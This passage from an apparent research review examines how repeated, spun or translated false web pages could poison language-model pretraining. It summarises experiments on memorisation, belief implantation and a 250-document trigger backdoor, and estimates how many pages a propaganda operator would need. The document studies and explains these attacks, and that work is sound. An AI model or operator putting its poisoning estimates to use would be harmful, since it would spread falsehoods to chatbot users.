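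Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget verbatim copies faster, and offer this as one reason deduplication improves models. The conclusion holds fairly well in the first three rows, but the difference vanishes with smaller batches and reverses in one run of the smaller model. Even in the large model, the difference appears mostly in recall of the exact wording. On paraphrased sentences, the constants were 0.25 and 0.23 at 500 billion tokens, and both were 0.21 at 1.5 trillion.

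In an experiment reported in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, varying the wording of the first fact and of the later ones independently. The model retained the first fact 44% to 48% of the time when the later facts came as varied examples, but only 8% to 9% of the time when they came as repeated statements. The wording of the first fact made no clear difference. This setup is far from pretraining, where the later text is billions of tokens of web pages, but it suggests that how long a claim lasts may depend less on its own wording than on what the model trains on afterwards.

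### How far apart the copies can be

If a gain fades completely before the next copy arrives, repetition achieves nothing. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between copies at which gains still accumulate. They estimate it by extending the retention line until it reaches zero.

For verbatim copies in the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the reported value of this point is 11.02 on a logarithmic scale of tokens. The logarithm must be base 10, which gives about 105 billion tokens, because a natural logarithm would give only about 61,000, less than a single batch.

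At 4.2 million tokens a step, 105 billion tokens is about 25,000 steps. With a decay constant of 0.25, the retention formula becomes

$$R(t)\approx 0.25\,\log_{10}\left(\frac{25{,}000}{t}\right)$$

About 60% of the gain then remains after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. The share falls by 25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in steps, so most of the forgetting happens early and the rest fades slowly. The same calculation for paraphrases gives 58%, 37% and 16%.

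The final mix in *Olmo 3* has 5.93 trillion tokens, so about 56 evenly spaced copies of a claim would keep the gaps within 105 billion tokens. That's a small number for a network of cloned sites, but gains only begin to accumulate at that point. As a rough approximation, suppose that every copy produces the same gain and that each gain fades separately by the formula above. With one copy every 50 billion tokens (roughly 120 copies in the Olmo mix), the model would retain only about 9% of a single copy's gain when the next copy arrived. With one every 10 billion (590 copies), it would retain about 91%, and with one every billion (5,900 copies), about 11 times a single copy's gain. The total eventually levels off because old gains fade as fast as new ones arrive, and its final level depends on how densely the copies occur.

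The threshold is very uncertain. Chang and colleagues observed forgetting for only about 1,500 steps and extrapolated to 25,000. Their estimates also vary a lot between conditions. In tests on exact sentences, the threshold was 234 billion tokens after training on paraphrases, more than twice the figure for verbatim copies. In tests on paraphrased sentences, it was slightly lower after training on paraphrases (87 billion) than on verbatim copies (95 billion). With batches one sixteenth the size, it fell to about 3 billion. The researchers describe the threshold as theoretical and expect it to differ between kinds of fact.

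Later work supports the more general point about density. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, each a randomly chosen number of times, up to 256. Models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. In six further runs, they inserted the texts at different stages of training and found that a model could forget text that appeared only early on.

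As corpora grow, a fixed number of cloned pages therefore has less effect, at least on how well a model memorises those pages. An operator also can't choose when in training its pages appear. Developers usually shuffle their data, so some copies will arrive close together and others after long gaps.

### What counts as a copy

The link between copies and memorisation was well established before Chang and colleagues' experiment. After Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 that deduplication greatly reduced verbatim copying, other researchers measured how memorisation changes with the number of duplicates. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) summarises this work as showing that larger models memorise more of their training data, and that models are more likely to memorise a passage that appears more often. However, the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that several studies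 found that models memorised even text with few or no duplicates.

Most of that early work examined duplicates that already existed in the training data. Wei and colleagues point out that such evidence can't show whether a model reproduces a common sentence because it appeared often or because it is simple and easy to predict. They removed this ambiguity by randomly choosing how often to insert each text.

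Early studies also generally counted only exact matches, so they missed some of the repetition. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted 100-token passages into books and trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Each passage appeared once, ten times verbatim, or ten times with some tokens replaced by plausible alternatives. They then measured how often a statistical test could pick out an inserted passage when it was paired with a new one, where guessing would score 0.5.

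The test scored 0.59 after one copy and 0.90 after ten exact copies. It scored 0.87 with four tokens changed in each altered version, and still scored 0.68 with 32 changed, about a third of the passage. The overlapping fragments evidently reinforced one another. Spun text should have a similar effect on memorisation, although this experiment used a small model and a short additional training run instead of full pretraining.

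### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

A model that can complete a sentence from its training data may still be unable to use the information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order, giving details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

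Models trained on one biography per person could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better. Training on five versions of each biography that differed in both wording and sentence order raised accuracy to 96.6%.

To find out why, the researchers examined the numbers inside the model as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on a single version, they could barely predict a person's employer from those numbers until just before the text named the company. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the person's birthday and university. A question that gives only the person's name leaves out that context. The model did better on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, answering 33% of those questions correctly.

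Variation keeps the model from depending on context. If the employer sometimes comes first and sometimes last, only the person's name reliably precedes it. Once a model had trained on varied biographies, the researchers could read all six details from its internal numbers as soon as the name had appeared. Sentence order mattered as well as wording. Five rewordings in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, whereas five shuffled versions of the same sentences gave about 70%.

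Two further results limit how far the 9.7% applies to a real model. In one, Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, each of whom still had only one biography, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach details to names, and it did the same for everyone else. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the added text apparently has to resemble the text that states the facts.

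In the other, the researchers included the questions about half of the people in pretraining. Accuracy on the remaining people was then 86.6% with only one biography each. Questions and answers made up most of that training data, a far larger share than in a web corpus. But web corpora still contain a lot of such material, along with varied descriptions of well-known people. A real model is therefore likely to make better use of unvaried text than the small models did.

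### Spun pages compared with plain clones

None of these experiments used spun web pages, so any comparison between spun pages and plain clones is an inference. Deduplication removes more of the plain clones before training, which leaves fewer copies of the claim in the training data. This probably matters more than any difference in what a single page teaches.

Plain clones that do get through are not obviously worse than reworded copies at making a claim more probable. In the OLMo experiment, verbatim copies had a larger immediate effect than paraphrases and ended at about the same level. Rewording may, however, make the model better able to use the claim in an answer, and how much it helps should depend on the kind of rewording. Articles spun by software that swaps synonyms but keeps the sentences in order resemble the biographies with varied wording and fixed order, which gave 41% accuracy.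 Articles that a language model has also rearranged resemble the versions that gave 96.6%. The gap is likely to be smaller in a real corpus, which already states many other facts in varied ways, because varied biographies of celebrities also improved the model's answers about everyone else.

How much variation helps also depends on where the claim appears in the article. A headline such as "Minister buys villa in France" puts the accusation beside the name, so even verbatim copies would link the two. Variation would help more with details that always appear deep inside an article, such as the name of a bank or the price of the villa.

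Crude spinning can also keep a model from learning the intended claim. If software replaces the name of a disease or product with an odd synonym, the model learns to associate the claim with a phrase that users are unlikely to type.

### Fact frequency and recall

Models trained on real corpora recall common facts much more reliably than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. For each fact, the study counted the training documents that contained both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The pattern was already strong after 125 billion tokens, early in a run of 1.7 trillion.

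Frequency is much less informative about any single fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English, this cutoff was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. Predicting success every time would have done about as well, because the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly. By their figures, the model failed to recall about 200 facts that appeared in at least 108 documents.

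Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in eight small models they trained on Wikipedia. The models chose the right answer 79% to 89% of the time when a fact's subject and object occurred together in at least 1,024 sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time for rarer facts. Larger models did better on the rare facts but not consistently on the common ones. *Predictable Confabulations* likewise treats recall as depending on model size and topic frequency together. A larger model may therefore need fewer copies to learn an obscure claim.

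How often the names in a fact appear in the training data also affects which questions about it a model answers correctly. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of OLMo correctly confirmed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul, but not that Raul has a brother named Diego. The models generally did better when the famous name came first. A false claim linking a famous politician to an unknown company might likewise appear more often in answers about the politician than in answers about the company.

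These studies show a correlation, but common facts also tend to be simpler than rare ones, and other text often supports them indirectly. Experiments that insert facts at controlled rates avoid this problem. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. They wrote hundreds of short texts for each fact in the style of advertisements, blog posts and forum replies, then inserted these at different rates while training models with 360 million parameters.

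Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from near chance to about 96%. Most of the improvement came within the first 300 encounters, and accuracy levelled off after around 1,000 encounters. This is good evidence that varied repetition can teach a model a claim that has no other support.

The number of pages an operator would need is harder to estimate. Gaber and colleagues' small models trained on only about 7.2 billion tokens, so 1,000 encounters meant one every 7 million tokens. To match that density in the Olmo mix, an operator would need more than 800,000 documents. If only the number of encounters mattered, 1,000 documents would be enough. Wei and colleagues' results show that density matters for memorisation, but larger models also learn more from each encounter, so the number needed for a large model is probably between these two figures.

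Teaching a model about obscure subjects may be harder than it seems. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued training finished models on documents about particular entities. The best predictor of whether a model learned anything new about an entity was how often that entity had appeared in the original pretraining. Gains on rare entities were small and brief, and the models never learned about some of them. In one run of 100 passes over the same documents, recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even as the model kept getting better at predicting the text.

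This complicates the idea that data voids are easy targets. Nothing contradicts an invented scandal about an unknown company, but the model has also learned little about the company that it could connect the scandal to. The operator would have to supply nearly all the text about the company as well as the claim. This disadvantage may be smaller in pretraining, since Gaber and colleagues' models did learn about entities that appeared nowhere else.

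### Translated copies

Much of the Pravda network's output is translated, and a translated copy may do very little to teach a model the claim in another language. Gaber and colleagues measured this by training models on two languages at once and varying how often each invented fact appeared in each language. When a small English–Arabic model was asked about a fact in one language, having seen it in the other counted for only 0.9% as much as having seen it in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion parameters. At the 1.9% rate, a hundred Russian articles would affect a model's English answers about as much as two English articles.

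The researchers traced the barrier to the use of different tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that every word had a different token in each copy, and knowledge did not pass between the copies either. They had also written each invented name in the local script, so the English and Arabic versions of a fact shared no tokens.

Liu and colleagues found that OLMo could recall some facts in languages where they were rare, because the same facts were common in English. This happened more with languages that use the Latin alphabet. This transfer was limited and occurred mostly with certain kinds of fact that involve names. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding French translations of the English biographies raised accuracy to about 40%.

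French or German versions of a story may therefore reinforce an English claim somewhat, especially if names keep their spelling, while Russian or Arabic versions would reinforce it much less. Both experiments with invented facts used models far smaller than today's chatbots, and the higher figure for the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that transfer between languages improves with model size. Still, a count of the Pravda network's articles in all languages greatly overstates how often a model is trained on the same claim in any one language.

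### What exact repetition costs the whole model

Repetition can also make a model worse in general. Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2022 that repeating a small part of the training data raised a model's loss on new text, and that a moderate number of repeats did more damage than very few or very many. They trained all their models on the same amount of data regardless of size, which researchers no longer do in such comparisons.

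Chudnovsky and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters and amounts of data matched to each size. In every run with repetition, the researchers drew 10% of the tokens from a smaller set of documents, which they repeated exactly, and the other 90% from documents outside that set. They varied the size of the set and the number of repeats together, so that the total stayed the same.

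The largest model did worst when about 4.5 million tokens of text appeared roughly 155 times. Across the runs, loss at the worst setting was only 1% to 4% higher than without repetition. But loss falls slowly as training continues, so making up even a small increase takes much more of it. The largest model did no better than one trained on unrepeated text with 67% as much computation.

Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from a trade-off between memorising the repeated text and learning patterns that apply to new text. They found the same peak in a simple statistical model with duplicated data, so the peak does not seem to depend on the details of language models. One plausible explanation is that a large set repeated a few times is still almost as useful as new text, and a tiny set repeated thousands of times takes up little of the model's capacity. Between these extremes,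 the set is repeated often enough for the model to memorise it and is large enough that doing so takes up a lot of capacity.

This gives developers a strong reason to remove exact copies whether or not they worry about propaganda. But an operator of cloned sites could not realistically damage a model this way, because 10% of the Olmo mix would be 593 billion tokens. At lower rates, the harm may be too small to notice. Wei and colleagues' insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens. Their models memorised inserted text without measurable loss of general ability, so a developer who checked only benchmark scores would have found nothing wrong.

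## When a repeated false claim competes with the truth

Most experiments on repetition used invented facts that no other training text contradicted, such as the existence of a spice called Arqous, which Gaber and colleagues taught their models about. But a false claim about a real country or politician often enters a corpus that already contains text that conflicts with it. The fourth premise of the case for concern is that models learn the false claim despite that text.

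Training pushes a model to match the proportions in its corpus, as in the example of Canberra and Sydney. The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, the majority version appears every time, but if it draws at random according to the probabilities, a claim made on 10% of the pages appears in about one answer in ten. Researchers have tested whether anything besides frequency shifts these shares, such as whether the false claims agree with each other, the style of the text or its apparent source.

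### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In some corpora the errors were random. One wrong solution might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11, while the next made an unrelated mistake. In other corpora, a single false rule produced all the errors in one type of problem. For example, every wrong solution that involved multiplying out brackets might use a(b + c) = ab + c instead of ab + ac.

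The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, but this can mislead. Suppose an error could take ten forms. A model that merely matched frequencies would give the right answer 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The right answer would win every comparison, although the model had no preference for it. In the revised version of the paper, Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

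$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when trained on random errors, so the right answer had a modest advantage. It had no advantage when they were trained on a consistent false rule: they scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. The contrast persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the right answer's share was 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the right answer on the main corpus, although some did on a second one.

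In one case, a model with 86 million parameters favored the right answer over a consistent error, giving the right answer 55.6% of the probability. The error corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

A plausible reason for the general pattern is that a model can't predict a random error from the problem, so it has to memorise each one, whereas one false rule covers thousands of problems. Krestnikov argued that models favour whichever set of answers they can compress into the shorter description, but withdrew that claim after two experiments failed to support it. The evidence that predictability matters is somewhat better. In a further test, one digit in each problem determined which of several wrong answers appeared with it. The models could learn this pattern, and the right answer's share fell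 to 43–45%. However, the right answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the corpus, and its lower share may only reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

Frequency had a much larger effect. Krestnikov varied the mix of right answers and consistent errors for the smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters, and counted how often it preferred the wrong answer:

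| Right answers to consistent errors in the corpus | Pairs in which the model preferred the error |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 53% |
| 40 to 60 | 72% |
| 30 to 70 | 85% |
| 20 to 80 | 90% |

The simple comparison is fair because each problem has only one wrong answer. The percentages are shares of problems, not probabilities. A model that had learned the 40-to-60 mix perfectly would give every wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and so prefer it in every pair. The small model learned the mix only roughly, so its preference varied from problem to problem.

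Random errors must outnumber right answers by much more to do the same damage. When each problem appeared with one right answer and four different random errors, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the right answer a probability of 36%, more than the 20% its frequency would predict. The remaining probability was split among the errors, so the right answer could still be the most probable one.

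### From arithmetic to news

Copies of one false story resemble consistent errors because they all make the same mistake. If sixty people writing separate pages misremember the price of a minister's house, they will probably give many different figures, and the correct figure may be the most common one even if most of the pages are wrong. But if an operator publishes sixty reworded versions of a false story, the pages look different and all give the same wrong figure.

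The analogy has several weaknesses, though. Krestnikov's false rules apply to thousands of problems, and a model that has learned one can use it on a problem it has never seen. A story about a minister's villa concerns a single event and gives a model no rule to apply elsewhere, so it is more like one wrong answer repeated many times.

Correct arithmetic follows from rules that a model can learn from other problems, which may be why the right answer did better than random errors. A model has no comparable rules for working out whether a minister bought a villa. Even the modest advantage for the truth that Krestnikov measured may therefore not exist for many news stories.

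Real facts are connected to one another. Text about French elections, museums and railways all supports the statement that Paris is the capital of France, so an operator who changes only that statement leaves the supporting text intact. Krestnikov's test on real text removed this support. Software replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and the models trained on an equal mix of true and altered text. They preferred the true version of new paragraphs only 46% to 49% of the time. A propaganda network could not alter an encyclopedia's whole account of the world this thoroughly and also supply half of a training corpus.

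Some evidence suggests that models favor the truth more often when a claim is connected to other knowledge. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a false rule's results against other kinds of mathematics, models with 86 million parameters preferred the right answer in 60.5% of pairs, up from 51.4%. But this result relies on the simple comparison, which can exaggerate a preference. Krestnikov makes no claims about the much larger models that companies sell.

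### Retraining models on false answers

A chatbot's developer may also update an existing model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. A false claim in that text has to displace something the model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this with four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They gave each general-knowledge question a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the wrong answers, for instance, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and the atomic number of gold is 78 instead of 79. They then wrote passages stating one answer or the other in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers.

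The poison rate in this experiment is the fraction of passages that state the wrong answer. At a poison rate of 10%, the models preferred the wrong answer in 5–9% of cases. That share rose to 27–33% at a poison rate of 50% and to over 55% at rates of 90% or more, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. The abstract puts the effect at over 55% for poison rates of "50–100%", but the detailed results don't support that figure at 50%.

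Between a quarter and a third of responses were ambiguous, and this share changed little as the poison rate rose. The false passages mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones rather than ambiguous ones. At a poison rate of 50%, wrong answers were probably no more common than correct ones, which suggests that the models' earlier knowledge gave the truth little or no advantage when the new text was evenly split between true and false claims.

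The training text contained only the 52 tested facts, so each one appeared constantly. A poison rate of 10% means that a tenth of the statements about a given fact were false, which is very different from poisoning a tenth of a web corpus. For a rarely mentioned fact, a few pages might reach that proportion while making up a negligible part of the corpus. But the experiment doesn't show that those pages would have the same effect if billions of tokens on other subjects separated them.

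This narrow training may also have damaged the models. Early in training on false passages, they could explain a wrong answer fluently, for example by saying that helium has four protons. Later they still gave the wrong answer, but their explanations became fragments or endless repetition. Some of the preferences at the end of training therefore come from models that no longer worked properly.

In Churina and colleagues' experiment, the largest shifts were on concrete, widely known facts, while specialised facts stayed comparatively stable. This result is harder to explain, because Liu and colleagues found that models recall frequently stated facts more reliably, so one might expect those facts to be the hardest to overturn. However, Churina and colleagues gave every fact similar exposure in the new training. This removed the protection a widely known fact would have on the web, where new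 text would also include far more correct statements of it.

The researchers compare their results to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a statement more likely to be true after seeing it repeatedly, even when they know better. They offer the comparison "purely as motivation, not equivalence". Repetition affects people's judgement of whether a statement is true, whereas in training it changes the probability of the next token, which would happen whether or not the model represented truth at all. We therefore can't use psychological studies to work out how many copies of a false claim it takes to influence a model, or whether a warning would help.

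### Local majorities

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) added false statements to training text without removing the true ones. The text gave the capitals of 43 countries, with 465 true statements for each of eleven target countries. The researchers added either 500 or 1,000 statements naming the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and continued training existing Qwen2.5 models on the combined text.

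With 500 false statements, which made up 52% of the statements about each target country, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, or 68%, both models favoured the false capital every time. They had presumably learned the real capitals in pretraining, but the false majority in the new text overrode that knowledge. As in the work by Churina and colleagues, the poison was highly concentrated. False statements made up about 35% of the tokens at the higher dose, and training went through the text three times.

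The false capitals had much less influence when the models had to use them in a game than when they were asked for the capital directly. Tian and Rizoiu built a game with eight city cards, in which a model answers seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. Eight models from several developers chose the false capital at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. In the game, their answers led to it only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements.

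Another experiment used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on data that included 100 passages based on the posts. These passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and most of the rest was background text, including true statements about the wider police action.

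In each of three training runs, the model then answered twelve questions about the fires. It said in 15 of the 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the claim's figure of 183, and others gave 13 or 133.

The researchers varied the number and the wording independently to separate their effects. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but described the people as "arrested for arson", 58% of answers repeated the accusation. When passages gave the wrong number but described the charges accurately, no answers did. This suggests that a model could learn the central accusation from a network of spun pages even if the copies disagree about names and figures. It also means that searching a model's answers for one telltale number would miss much of the effect.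 However, the evidence comes from one family of claims and one small model.

Further training can change the outcome again, but only if the text addresses the claim. After training on text that left out the target countries, models gave the false capitals slightly more often than before. After training on the correct statements, they preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted claim

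A model that repeats a false claim might abandon it as soon as a user objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models hold claims added by further training. They counted a claim as deeply held if the model used it in related tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements. Most of their experiments used Meta's chatbot model Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 24 false claims, they had another model write 40,000 varied documents that treated the claim as true, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

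One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The retrained model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the claim influenced its answers about bakery safety. Telling a retrained model that it had just learned something false weakened most implanted claims only slightly. Most also persisted through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. More time to reason made little difference, because the model rarely changed its position while reasoning.

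Plausibility mattered a great deal, and the researchers had more trouble getting models to adopt claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model trained on that claim used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false version predicted success fairly well.

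Explicit warnings had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. Another version also listed the false parts. Either warning weakened the model's belief in the most absurd claims but made little or no difference to its belief in the more plausible ones. The model could easily recognise such a document as false when asked about it directly, but apparently did not apply this ability during training.

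In one clear exception, the model did not adopt the claim in ordinary use after training on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role.

The documents in this experiment had a short warning followed by a page of text that supported the falsehood. A good fact-check argues against the claim throughout and states what is true, so most of its tokens train the model against the claim. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fact-checks spread the claims they correct. The result is more worrying for pages that copy a false article in full under a label such as "disputed".

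The documents also differed more from one another than most spun pages do. When the researchers replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of a single text, the model did about as well on direct questions about the false claim but was much less likely to apply it to related matters. Rewriting one article many times may therefore be enough to change a chatbot's answer to a direct question, but changing how it reasons about the wider subject would probably require many different kinds of document.

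### Style and apparent source

An operator with only a few texts might try to compensate by imitating a reliable publication. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this idea using biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, they wrote two incompatible accounts in different styles, with five texts for each account, and trained existing models on all of them. Because each account had the same number of texts, any preference for one had to come from its style.

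The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 preferred the newspaper version to the social media version in 61% of tests and to a version written like a novel in 64%. It preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text in 60%. A model with no preference would score 50%. Much of the effect came from birth dates, for which Llama 2 preferred newspaper style to social media style in 78% of tests, compared with 53% for the person's employer. This preference was stronger in larger models and reached 77% in one model of similar size from another family.

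To explain this, the researchers proposed that models learn which features of a text predict its agreement with other texts. If newspaper-style text has usually matched the rest of the corpus and fiction has not, style helps predict agreement. They tested the idea by attributing statements to invented newspapers. When some newspapers agreed with most other texts about one group of people, the model preferred those newspapers' accounts of a second group, for whom conflicting accounts had equal support. The researchers could also remove the preference for newspaper style by giving both styles equal support, and reverse it by having most texts agree with the novels. Models thus seem to favor a style because most other text has agreed with it.

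This could help a network such as CopyCop, which mostly publishes reworded versions of real news. If a model learned to associate a site's name or style with accurate reports, it might also become more likely to learn the site's occasional fabrications. But the invented newspapers' names appeared at the start of every statement, whereas extraction software often removes a site's name with the rest of the layout. The same mechanism could make crudely spun pages less influential, since odd synonyms are rare in reliable text.

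Evidence is mixed on whether naming sources makes a false claim more effective. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, suggested that models might learn during training to give more weight to documents that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by rewriting their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect of the false claims on some tests, but stating the claim clearly and consistently mattered more than citing credible sources or making the documents realistic.

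These results may be compatible. In the experiment with invented newspapers, sources disagreed, so knowing which ones usually matched the majority helped the model predict the text. All the documents about a given cake temperature agreed, so knowing their sources didn't help the model predict it. Repetition can also outweigh source when a model reads documents to answer a question rather than training on them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models prefer some types of source to others, but that repeating information from a less credible source can reverse the preference.

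### How much contrary text there is

If frequency is usually the main factor, the number of false pages an operator needs depends on how many pages already state the truth. Suppose an operator wants 60% of the statements about a fact to be false, and 10,000 documents in the final corpus state it correctly. The operator then needs 15,000 false documents in the corpus. At the average survival rate in *Olmo 3*, one in eighty, a crawler would have to collect 1.2 million of the operator's pages. That is about a third of the 3.6 million articles that the American Sunlight Project estimated the Pravda network publishes each year, on all subjects and in all languages. If only 20 documents state the fact correctly, the operator needs 30 false ones in the corpus and about 2,400 crawled pages. The 60% figure comes from small models and simple claims, so these numbers only indicate how much the difficulty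 varies.

Many fabricated stories have even less competition, because people rarely write that something did not happen until someone claims it did. Thousands of pages may discuss a prime minister without saying that he does not own a villa in Marseille. They make the story somewhat less likely if it conflicts with what they report about his income or travels, but they don't offer another ending to the sentence "The prime minister's villa is in". The story is therefore closer to the claim about the invented spice than to the one about a false capital of France. Direct denials appear only after the story has attracted attention, and a fabrication that few people read may never receive one.

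Claims about recent events fit this pattern. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using a smaller Llama model's internal activations. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods that contradicted established knowledge, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended, because the model had seen no text contradicting them.

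## How many poisoned documents it takes, and what survives chatbot training

Suppose an operator gets 1,000 false pages into a corpus, and the developer then doubles the corpus with other text, halving the false pages' share. Training on more text gives some protection if the pages' effect depends on that share. If it depends on their number, the same pages could influence small and large models alike. Experiments support both possibilities, largely because researchers have measured different effects.

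### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

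Each poisoned document opened with a piece of ordinary text, followed by an invented trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was that the model would produce gibberish whenever it met the trigger. To detect this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

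A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so they still worked when their share of the text was less than a twentieth as large.

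The number varied somewhat with model size. In the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, the gibberish starts at about 100 to 125 poisoned documents for the two largest models and 150 to 250 for the smallest. Larger models learn more from each example, which would help to offset the extra clean text they are trained on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because varying the amount of clean text for a model of one size also made little difference.

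Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same batch, possibly because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate weight updates. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

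### Why extra text does not dilute a trigger

A model that has fully learned the proportions in its corpus will produce gibberish after the trigger with a probability of roughly

$$P(\text{gibberish}\mid\text{trigger})=\frac{n_{\text{poisoned}}}{n_{\text{poisoned}}+n_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. For an invented phrase, $n_{\text{clean}}$ is zero, so the probability is 1 whether the corpus has a billion tokens or a trillion. Clean text can weaken the backdoor only by making the model forget the association after it sees one poisoned document and before it sees the next.

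For a false claim, the equivalent of $n_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of documents that state the truth. If a developer doubles a corpus by adding similar text, that number roughly doubles, and the operator needs twice as many false documents to keep the same ratio. On this account, the poison's effect depends on its share of the text about the subject, not its share of the whole corpus.

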